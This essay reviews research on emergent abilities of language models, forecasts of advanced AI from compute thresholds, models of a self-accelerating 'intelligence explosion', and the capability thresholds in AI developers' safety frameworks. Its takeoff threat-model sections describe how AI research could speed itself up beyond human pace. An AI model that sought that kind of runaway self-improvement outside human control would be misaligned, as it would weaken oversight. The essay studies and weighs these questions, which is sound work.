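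The image experiments prove that a choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it created the jumps in language models. The arithmetic experiment is better evidence that it did, though it covers two tasks in one family of models. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in their list of limitations that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages, which is much more cautious than the title of their article.

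"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" warns that with enough comparisons, some jumps will turn up by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, which researchers could combine with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes around 88,000 combinations, although the paper gives the total as about a million.

### Results that only count when they are complete

Wei's main reply was that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful to them than a guess that is further off. Any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. The same is true of a computer program that has to run, or a proof in which one false step invalidates the result.

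This reply is correct about usefulness, but it does not refute Schaeffer's argument about the underlying change. In the table, a model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.99 has changed modestly inside, while a person who relies on whole answers will notice a great difference. A reader of a scaling curve needs to know whether it shows the underlying change or the change in usefulness.

Wei accepted that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the jump in the score people care about, but as of 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

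### Smooth metrics that measure something else

A metric can improve smoothly without the ability improving. In 2022, Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, the loss on the correct answers improved even while the scores stayed near chance, which supports the sceptics' view that the jumps are an effect of the metric. But on three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the wrong options rose as well, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong options widened only at the model size where the score began to climb. Below that size, the smooth improvement in loss did not reflect a better ability to identify the right answer.

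*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) makes a similar objection to the Brier score. On a four-option test where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts its full confidence in option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks twice as good, though neither has learned anything about the questions. An improvement is therefore evidence of ability only if it brings the score below 0.75.

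Du and colleagues think this explains why the jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared in Schaeffer's second test. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model had a better Brier score than guessing on the four tasks shown. They had to assume how Schaeffer's team scaled the numbers, so their explanation is plausible but doesn't refute the result.

Wei and colleagues also tested three other tasks with metrics that give partial credit for text, and found that the jump remained. This is weaker evidence for a real jump than it appears, because a metric that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, give higher scores for unbroken or well-ordered runs of matching words, and in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues both dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

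### Abilities that begin below a certain loss

The best evidence for a real threshold comes from an experiment by Du and colleagues. They trained more than 30 language models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

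On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all models stayed at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. By either measure, the models did no better than guessing until their loss reached the same level.

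Small models' difficulty with the multiple-choice format can't fully explain the late gains, because one of the eight tests that improved steadily, on reading comprehension, had a similar format. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests with late gains are just harder. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also reports a flat stretch followed by a rise on MMLU and a test of common sense, using a continuous metric.

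The evidence is weaker for the word problems. Du and colleagues report only exact matches for them, so the formula for whole answers could explain the flat stretch. The loss figure of 2.2 applies only to this experiment, because loss depends on the text and on how the developers divide it into tokens.

Once the loss drops below 2.2, the scores climb gradually. The curve bends at that point without jumping, as the magnetism of iron does at its critical temperature. This supports the claim that some abilities have a threshold, but gives little support to the claim that change past the threshold is abrupt.

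If an ability depends on a model's loss, that would also help explain why it appears at different sizes in different models. A developer can reach a given loss with a small model and a lot of text, or with a larger model and less text, so the number of parameters at which the ability appears would depend on how much text the developer used.

### Jumps during training

The comparisons so far have been between fully trained models of different sizes. Researchers can also track a single model during training, where some changes are sharp whichever metric is used.

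In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, small components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and the text now reads "Harry", an induction head makes "Potter" more likely. In models with more than one layer, these components formed within a short period early in training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the training loss showed a visible bump. Loss is a continuous metric, so this jump cannot be explained by a discontinuous way of scoring.

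However, an ability that appears suddenly during training may not appear suddenly as model size increases. Induction heads formed in small models as well as large ones, so a researcher who compared only finished models with two or more layers would find the ability they provide in all of them.

Sudden generalisation, which researchers call grokking, is another case. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 97. The networks soon memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on new examples rose quickly to almost 100%.

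Neel Nanda and colleagues then worked out which calculation one such network had learned, and measured how much of it was in place at each stage of training. The calculation formed gradually while the test score stayed flat. The score rose sharply when the calculation had become strong and the network was losing its memorised answers. There was a smooth measure of progress, but the researchers could construct it only after they understood the finished network, so it would not have helped anyone following the test score to predict whether it would rise.

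Hidden progress does not rule out a true phase transition. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes theoretical work in which a simplified network switches discontinuously between two competing solutions, one that memorises and one that generalises. Physicists classify the freezing of water as the same kind of transition.

Hong and Hong trained a tiny language model, with 3.6 million parameters, to write Shakespeare one letter at a time. The length of its words and the number that were real English words changed at a distinct point early in training, while the ordinary loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong take this as evidence of a reorganisation that does not depend on the metric. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. If the chance of a correct letter rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of a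 correct five-letter word rises from 0.08 to 0.59. The experiment shows that small models can also have sudden-looking changes, but it does not settle whether the scoring produces them.

Chance can also affect the size at which an ability appears, because developers start each training run from random numbers. Large models are so expensive that developers usually train only one per size. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting point. Near the size where an ability appeared, some runs learned the task well and others hardly at all, with few in between. The share of runs that succeeded changed gradually with size.

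Suppose the share of training runs that succeed at a task is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% at five successive model sizes. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance that the runs all fail up to some size and all succeed above it. A plot of those runs would then show a sharp threshold, even though the probability of success rises in a straight line. Climate modellers face the same difficulty when the Atlantic circulation collapses in some runs and recovers in others under the same emissions.

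A smooth average can also hide real jumps. Eric Michaud and colleagues have suggested that networks learn language as many separate pieces, each of which a network either has or lacks. If networks acquire these pieces at many different model sizes, the overall loss declines smoothly, just as 1,000 patches of permafrost with evenly spread thresholds thaw at a steady total rate. The ability to do a task that depends on one piece, or on several at once, could still appear suddenly, so a smooth pretraining loss is poor evidence about any single ability.

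### Predicting scores from smaller models

Sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties, although the 2022 definition combines them. A solar eclipse is sudden, but astronomers can predict it to the second. For anyone preparing for a new ability, its predictability matters more than how steeply the score climbs.

In his 2023 reply, Wei noted that OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's losses from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but wrote that other behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half of it. Researchers have since narrowed this gap in predictability somewhat.

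Snell and colleagues studied the hardest case, in which every existing model is still at chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, so a weaker model can do the task after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on more examples makes this possible for even weaker models.

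The researchers describe each curve with a simple formula:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The method is to fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, measure how E shifts as the amount shrinks, and extrapolate to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This estimates the loss at which future models will start to beat chance without fine-tuning.

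The method was tested on four benchmarks where larger models had already passed the threshold, so its predictions could be checked. On all four, the best estimate was within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases, the method could predict the threshold using models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach it.

That improves on Wei's "half the computation", but a factor of four still gives little warning. It is smaller than the gap between one PaLM model and the next, and far smaller than the 66-fold gap between the two Chinchilla models. The method also needs examples of the task, so it cannot reveal an ability nobody has thought to test for.

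Another approach is to measure very low success rates directly. Shengding Hu and colleagues proposed letting a model try a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, which can distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from zero. Researchers can then extrapolate from small models' success rates to larger models, as in the three-digit addition example. This works when a computer can check answers quickly, as it can for programs and arithmetic.

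Scores on multiple-choice tests have been harder to predict. In 2024, Schaeffer and a larger group of co-authors investigated why, given that the loss was predictable. They found that the score depends on the probabilities of the specific wrong options as well as the right one, and that these also change with model size. If the right option rises from 2 to 4% while a wrong one rises from 3 to 5%, the model has doubled the probability of the right answer but still gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. This partly answers Wei's objection, and it also qualifies the hope, raised by the 2023 article, that a continuous metric would be enough to make abilities predictable.

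Snell and colleagues note that forecasts of a model's performance are often highly accurate once the model has begun to beat chance. It is harder to forecast when flat performance will start to improve.

### Where the dispute stands

The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Scoring methods and small tests explain much of the apparent suddenness in arithmetic, and probably in many other tasks with long exact answers. On some exam benchmarks, performance still stays flat and then climbs gradually, even when measured with continuous metrics. Researchers can predict some thresholds a short way ahead, but they have no general theory of when abilities appear. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical understanding as very limited and reports that the 2022 definition remains the most widely used.

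Part of the remaining disagreement is over the word "emergent", much as climate scientists argue over "tipping point". Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object that a sudden jump in a score has little to do with emergence as physicists use the term. Physicists call a property emergent if it lets them describe a system more simply while ignoring most of its parts, as pressure describes a fluid without tracking each molecule. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt. To show it in a language model, researchers would have to find new and simpler internal representations, which test scores alone can't reveal.

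The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that arguments about metrics miss the point but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the models' abilities are genuinely emergent. He argues that they arise from the interaction of many simple parts and that nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. An ability could be emergent in this sense and still improve gradually. Shu and colleagues instead use the term for the behaviour that a model approaches as its size, data and training grow without limit. That definition does not specify the size at which a particular ability will appear.

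The evidence is also dated. Nearly all of it comes from models trained between 2020 and 2024, on tasks that are easy for today's leading models. Developers now also get large gains from training models to reason after pretraining, and from letting them reason for longer. A plot of scores against pretraining computation therefore explains less about an ability than it did in 2022, and it isn't enough to determine how sudden the gains of 2026 were.

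### Weak abilities before the jump

If an ability improves smoothly under a valid metric, weaker models already had some of it. This gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate, but it is less reassuring for anyone worried about misuse, because a model that scores near zero may already succeed occasionally.

The model in the table that gets 1% of its 20-token answers right has a 69% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, which can be useful to someone able to check each result. An evaluator who gave the model one attempt at each of 50 questions would probably have recorded a zero. In such a case, the ability begins to matter before the scores jump.

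On long tasks, an improvement that looks minor on a smooth metric can greatly increase how often a model finishes. If a task has 100 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37%. Evaluators have a better chance of anticipating such a jump if they measure both the single steps and the whole task.

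## Forecasts that place advanced AI at a compute threshold

Snell and colleagues could sometimes predict when an ability would appear from models trained with a quarter of the computation it needed. Other forecasters have tried to predict much further ahead, to AI that could do almost all the intellectual work people do. They measure progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A new method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute.

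Nobody knows how much effective compute advanced AI would need, so the forecasters assign a probability to each possible amount and use the trend in effective compute to estimate when that amount would be reached.

### A small example

Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) every year, and a forecaster spreads the probability like this:

| Year | Effective compute, compared with today | Chance that the threshold lies in this step | Chance of having crossed it |
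|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 100 times | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | 10,000 times | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 100,000 times | 20% | 70% |
| 6 | 1 million times | 15% | 85% |
| 7 | 10 million times | 10% | 95% |
| Later or never | more | 5% | – |

The median forecast is four years from now. If growth slowed after the second year to a factor of ten every two years, the median would move to six years from now, even though the AI would need the same amount of compute.

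If two years pass and the ability has not appeared, the forecaster drops the first two rows and scales up the others so that they again total 100%. The chance for the third year rises from 15% to 18%, and the median moves four or five months later.

The last column rises smoothly, even though the example assumes one sharp threshold, because the forecaster is uncertain where that threshold lies. Similarly, the chance of crossing Greenland's threshold rises steadily with warming because the range of estimates for it is wide. A smooth forecast is therefore not evidence that advanced AI will arrive gradually.

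### From one threshold to a range

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this method to AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation training such an AI might require. The lowest estimate started from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41. Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three estimates in between, which assumed a network roughly as powerful as a brain and differed in how much training it would need. The resulting forecast was about even odds of such AI by 2050.

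Evolution and childhood did not train brains the way developers train networks, so these figures are weak evidence of where a threshold lies. Cotra's forecast also changed quickly. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced the single threshold with a range in 2023. In Davidson's model, different tasks need different amounts of effective compute, so AI automates them one after another. Davidson's central guess was that full automation of intellectual work would take 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2022, and that AI able to do a fifth of that work, weighted by economic value, would take one ten-thousandth as much.

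With tenfold growth each year, crossing that range would take four years. Davidson's central estimate was about three years, because partial automation attracts investment and speeds up research. The width of the range largely determines how abrupt the change is, as it does for the patches of permafrost with different thresholds. Nobody has measured the width, so the three-year estimate depends on a guess about it.

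Later models have often narrowed the target from the whole economy to AI research. Thomas Kwa published one such model in February 2026, which is listed in *Notes*, a web page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa based it on a larger model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

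### Whether compute sets the threshold

All these forecasts assume that what AI can do depends mainly on compute. Differences in training methods challenge that assumption. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a training stage after pretraining that rewards a model for good results.

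The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is large. On an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, o3 scores 147 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released almost 11 months later, scores 159. If the two scales are the same, as the similar scores for o3 suggest, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was nearly twice the 12 points that OpenAI's models gained over the next 11 months.

A forecaster can try to fix the method by converting each improvement into an equivalent amount of training computation, but this works well only if the conversion is about the same for every task. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The same changes in method apparently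 helped much more on some tasks than on others.

The amount of computation used for each answer also moves the threshold. Suppose a task becomes possible when a + b/2 reaches 5, where a is the number of factors of ten added to training computation and b is the number added to the computation used for each answer. With b at zero, a developer needs 100,000 times more training computation, but using 100 times more computation for each answer reduces that to 10,000 times. If training computation grows tenfold a year, the task becomes possible a year earlier, and a rich customer might get the ability first.

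Even measurements of effective compute depend on the benchmarks and model sizes used. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public datasets and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, so harder tests might give different numbers. Some methods also help large models much more than small ones.

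A compute threshold therefore holds for one set of conditions, like the 40% deforestation figure for the Amazon. Better methods and longer reasoning may be equivalent to a few factors of ten more compute. That is small compared with the 17 factors of ten between Cotra's lowest and highest figures, but it could determine whether a forecast about the next three years is right.

### When research speeds itself up

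Another threshold claim is that AI research will become self-accelerating past some point. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this with a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out when each neutron produces, on average, slightly less than one new neutron, and runs away when a little more uranium raises that number above one. Whether AI research behaves this way depends on numbers that can't be derived from the comparison.

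*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Two METR researchers wrote it with seven other economists, according to METR (2026). Full automation of AI research isn't sufficient for such acceleration, because research may get harder faster than the AI systems doing it improve. The economists point out that people often treat full automation as sufficient.

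The usual condition concerns a number called r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling its efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on them. If each doubling of cumulative research effort brings r doublings of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Starting from a first doubling of six months, this gives:

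| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The critical value of r is one, as it is for feedback gain. When r is below one, efficiency keeps rising ever more slowly, whereas a change with a gain below one stops at a finite total. With r at 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in about 20 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point, perhaps because the AI researchers had used up the easier improvements. An "intelligence explosion" of this kind would end at a higher level, much as the two-state model settles after it tips.

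### Estimates on both sides of one

There is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of its use of AI.

Part of this speed-up may have another cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's capability scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, so the second may also have come from training models to reason. METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, but both accounts could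 be partly right. A doubled rate shows that a feedback exists, but not that r exceeds one, because Anthropic's computing power and staff were also growing.

Direct estimates of r are inconclusive. In 2024 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, estimated it for several kinds of software and got values both above and below one, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two effects of better AI software: it can do a larger share of research tasks, and it needs less computation for the tasks it already does. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve quickly enough, and neither can make up for the other. Based on recent data, the first is probably improving fast enough, while the second is "on the knife-edge". Acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. As with simulated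 climate cascades, that share equals a real probability only if the spread of the inputs matches the actual uncertainty about them, but Tadepalli at least based the inputs on measured trends.

Small measurement errors matter a great deal when the estimate is close to one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that gain appears only at the larger scale. At the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient, which is the relevant number if the stock of chips stops growing.

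Davidson expects the error to be small in practice because companies probably measure progress every few months, when their training runs have grown only a little. In the example, however, the error is substantial. Because r depends on growth rates, the correction multiplies r by ln 2.5/ln 3.3, or about 0.76. This would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9, changing the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

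### Scarce chips and slow experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If research output grew with the square root of the number of researchers and the square root of experimental compute, 100 times as many AI researchers on the same chips would do only 10 times as much research. The critical value of r would rise from one to two. Erdil and Besiroglu have long argued that growing compute drove much of the past progress in algorithms, so a surge of AI researchers without more chips would soon be limited by compute.

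Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This argument works if small experiments are enough, but it is weaker if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest in use. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) lists the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, among the advances that showed benefits only at large scale.

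In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models, the two were complements, which would prevent or severely limit one. Data on four companies over ten years are too limited to establish which version is right.

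Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also consider how long it takes to train each new system. Suppose r is 2, as in the bottom row of the table, but each doubling of efficiency requires a three-month training run. The acceleration then ends at the third doubling, and each later one takes three months, so efficiency still grows 16-fold a year. Long training runs can therefore prevent runaway acceleration while progress remains fast. Developers could also use some of the efficiency gains to shorten the training runs.

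Data might be another limit, since the supply of human writing grows slowly. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that most improvements in pretraining data came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work, so automated AI researchers might be able to do it too.

The disagreement was still wide in November 2026, when Patel hosted Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil described an explosion in which fixed computing power and roughly fixed data yield perhaps ten years of progress in six months. That would require the feedback to continue through many factors of ten before it died out. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20% chance within three years and said the evidence did not justify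 a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

Erdil doubted the explosion but was still too cautious about dates. The forecast in Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu was that human-level AI would take another three decades. By the 2026 debate, Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040.

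### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Five days before the debate, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls the loss perplexity, which is the same measure in another form, and argues that AI developers should use it to compare models and agree on safety standards.

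In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, which meet at a bend in February 2026. (Cotra also made the 2020 forecast.) Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

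This is a real acceleration if the measurements are sound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. The test set is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can change the loss per token. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, and the timing supports that view, since GPT-4o appeared almost two years before the bend.

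A bend in the curve is nevertheless weak evidence of a threshold. Fitting two lines that may meet at any point will usually produce a bend, much as the Ditlevsens' method found a collapse date even for an ocean that could not tip. More importantly, METR plotted loss against release dates. Evidence of a compute threshold would have to come from a plot of loss against effective compute, where the slope would change at a particular amount. If OpenAI began to increase its effective compute faster, loss would fall faster over time even without a threshold.

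In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong gives a plausible account of this kind, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then apply all that research at once, with much more computing power than it had used before.

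The earlier part of the record fits this account. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the "seven times" figure compares a short period of fast progress with a long period of very little. Along METR's two lines, the average fall from the end of 2022 to the autumn of 2026 is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, which makes the recent rate three to four times the average. Catching up can explain much of that difference, but the faster rate would then be temporary, so another year of equally fast progress would count against this explanation.

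AI may also have contributed to the acceleration, but the loss curve doesn't show how much came from AI and how much from people and chips. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, so on his view AI's largest effect would still be to come.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from a Swedish technology site, reports on a METR note of 5 December about two capability indexes that show no break matching the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. To explain the gap, the METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer answers. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models became much more capable while their pretraining loss hardly moved. In 2026, loss fell quickly without a corresponding jump in the indexes. A single threshold in pretraining loss, or in the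 compute behind it, would therefore have missed the capability gains of 2023 to 2025 and exaggerated the change in 2026.

This also limits what a cap on pretraining loss could achieve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve in reply to Pachocki and stressed that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that existing base models may be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, AI research could accelerate without any further fall in pretraining loss.

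## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety thresholds on what a model can do, rather than on compute or pretraining loss. Each has published a framework that names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and explains how the company will test for them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

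A capability threshold is a policy benchmark, like the 1.5 °C limit. A company that sets one has to decide how much ability would be unacceptable without better safeguards. It doesn't have to believe that the ability will appear abruptly, or that the danger starts at that level. The company must then recognize when a model reaches the threshold, which has turned out to be much harder than companies expected.

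### One biological threshold at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that could help non-experts cause harm with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, applies its threshold to AI that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them with potentially catastrophic results. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets the threshold at meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets it at enough help for people with low to medium resources to result in additional expected harm on a severe scale.

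None of these definitions contains a number. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the chance would triple but still be tiny, and the words "significantly" and "meaningful" don't settle which of those facts matters more. Google DeepMind's reference to expected harm is more precise in principle, but applying it requires guessing how many people would try and how many deaths each success would cause. At a million deaths per success, the model would add 20,000 expected deaths if 100 people tried and 200 if only one did.

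Anthropic requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that reach this threshold. These protections include measures against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the more extreme "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development.

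### Acting before the threshold is certain

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce matching safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) explained the third version, it described the original as a response to risks that did not yet exist but could emerge rapidly.

The 2023 policy also set a margin of safety, under which tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged in the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

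Anthropic thought that the missing margin posed little risk at the time, because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Regular testing works best when abilities grow gradually. If a dangerous ability appeared abruptly between two rounds of tests, the company would already have the model by the time it found out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists sudden change with scale as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned AI.

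In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it described as a precaution. The model had done well enough on tests that the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. Someone who heard only that Anthropic had activated the safeguards could easily have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

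OpenAI has since reasoned the same way about hacking. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but after testing a newer one it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. In both cases, the company acted when it could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. The model may still be well below the threshold at that point, and how far below depends on how good the tests are.

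### The biological "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026, Anthropic had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology: its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But these tests largely measure knowledge, and making a biological weapon also takes practical skill, so passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high.

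More direct evidence has to come from laboratory studies that compare novices who have AI help with novices who don't. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory but considers the results ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers release more powerful models before the results are in.

A trial can easily miss a real effect when success is rare. Suppose AI help raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult procedure from 5% to 10%, and researchers put 100 people in each group. In about one trial in nine, the group with AI would do no better than the group without it. In most of the remaining trials, the AI group would do better, but the difference would be too small to be statistically significant. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe.

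Anthropic also has a higher biological threshold, for models that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whose help a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. The company revised the threshold's wording in May 2026 and later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that this judgement depends mostly on people who worked with the model and found its advice inadequate. Fewer than ten of them may have been experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Expert judgement is probably a better guide to practical danger than a multiple-choice test, but such a small group can't locate a threshold precisely.

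### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic kept capability thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy but weakened its commitments for models that cross them. The new version drops an earlier promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that Anthropic would pause if necessary. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

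Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections. Protecting models from theft by hostile states, which the old policy would have required at a higher level, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model to contain the risks if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures.

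In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report covering its models. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. In some cases, outside reviewers must examine the reports.

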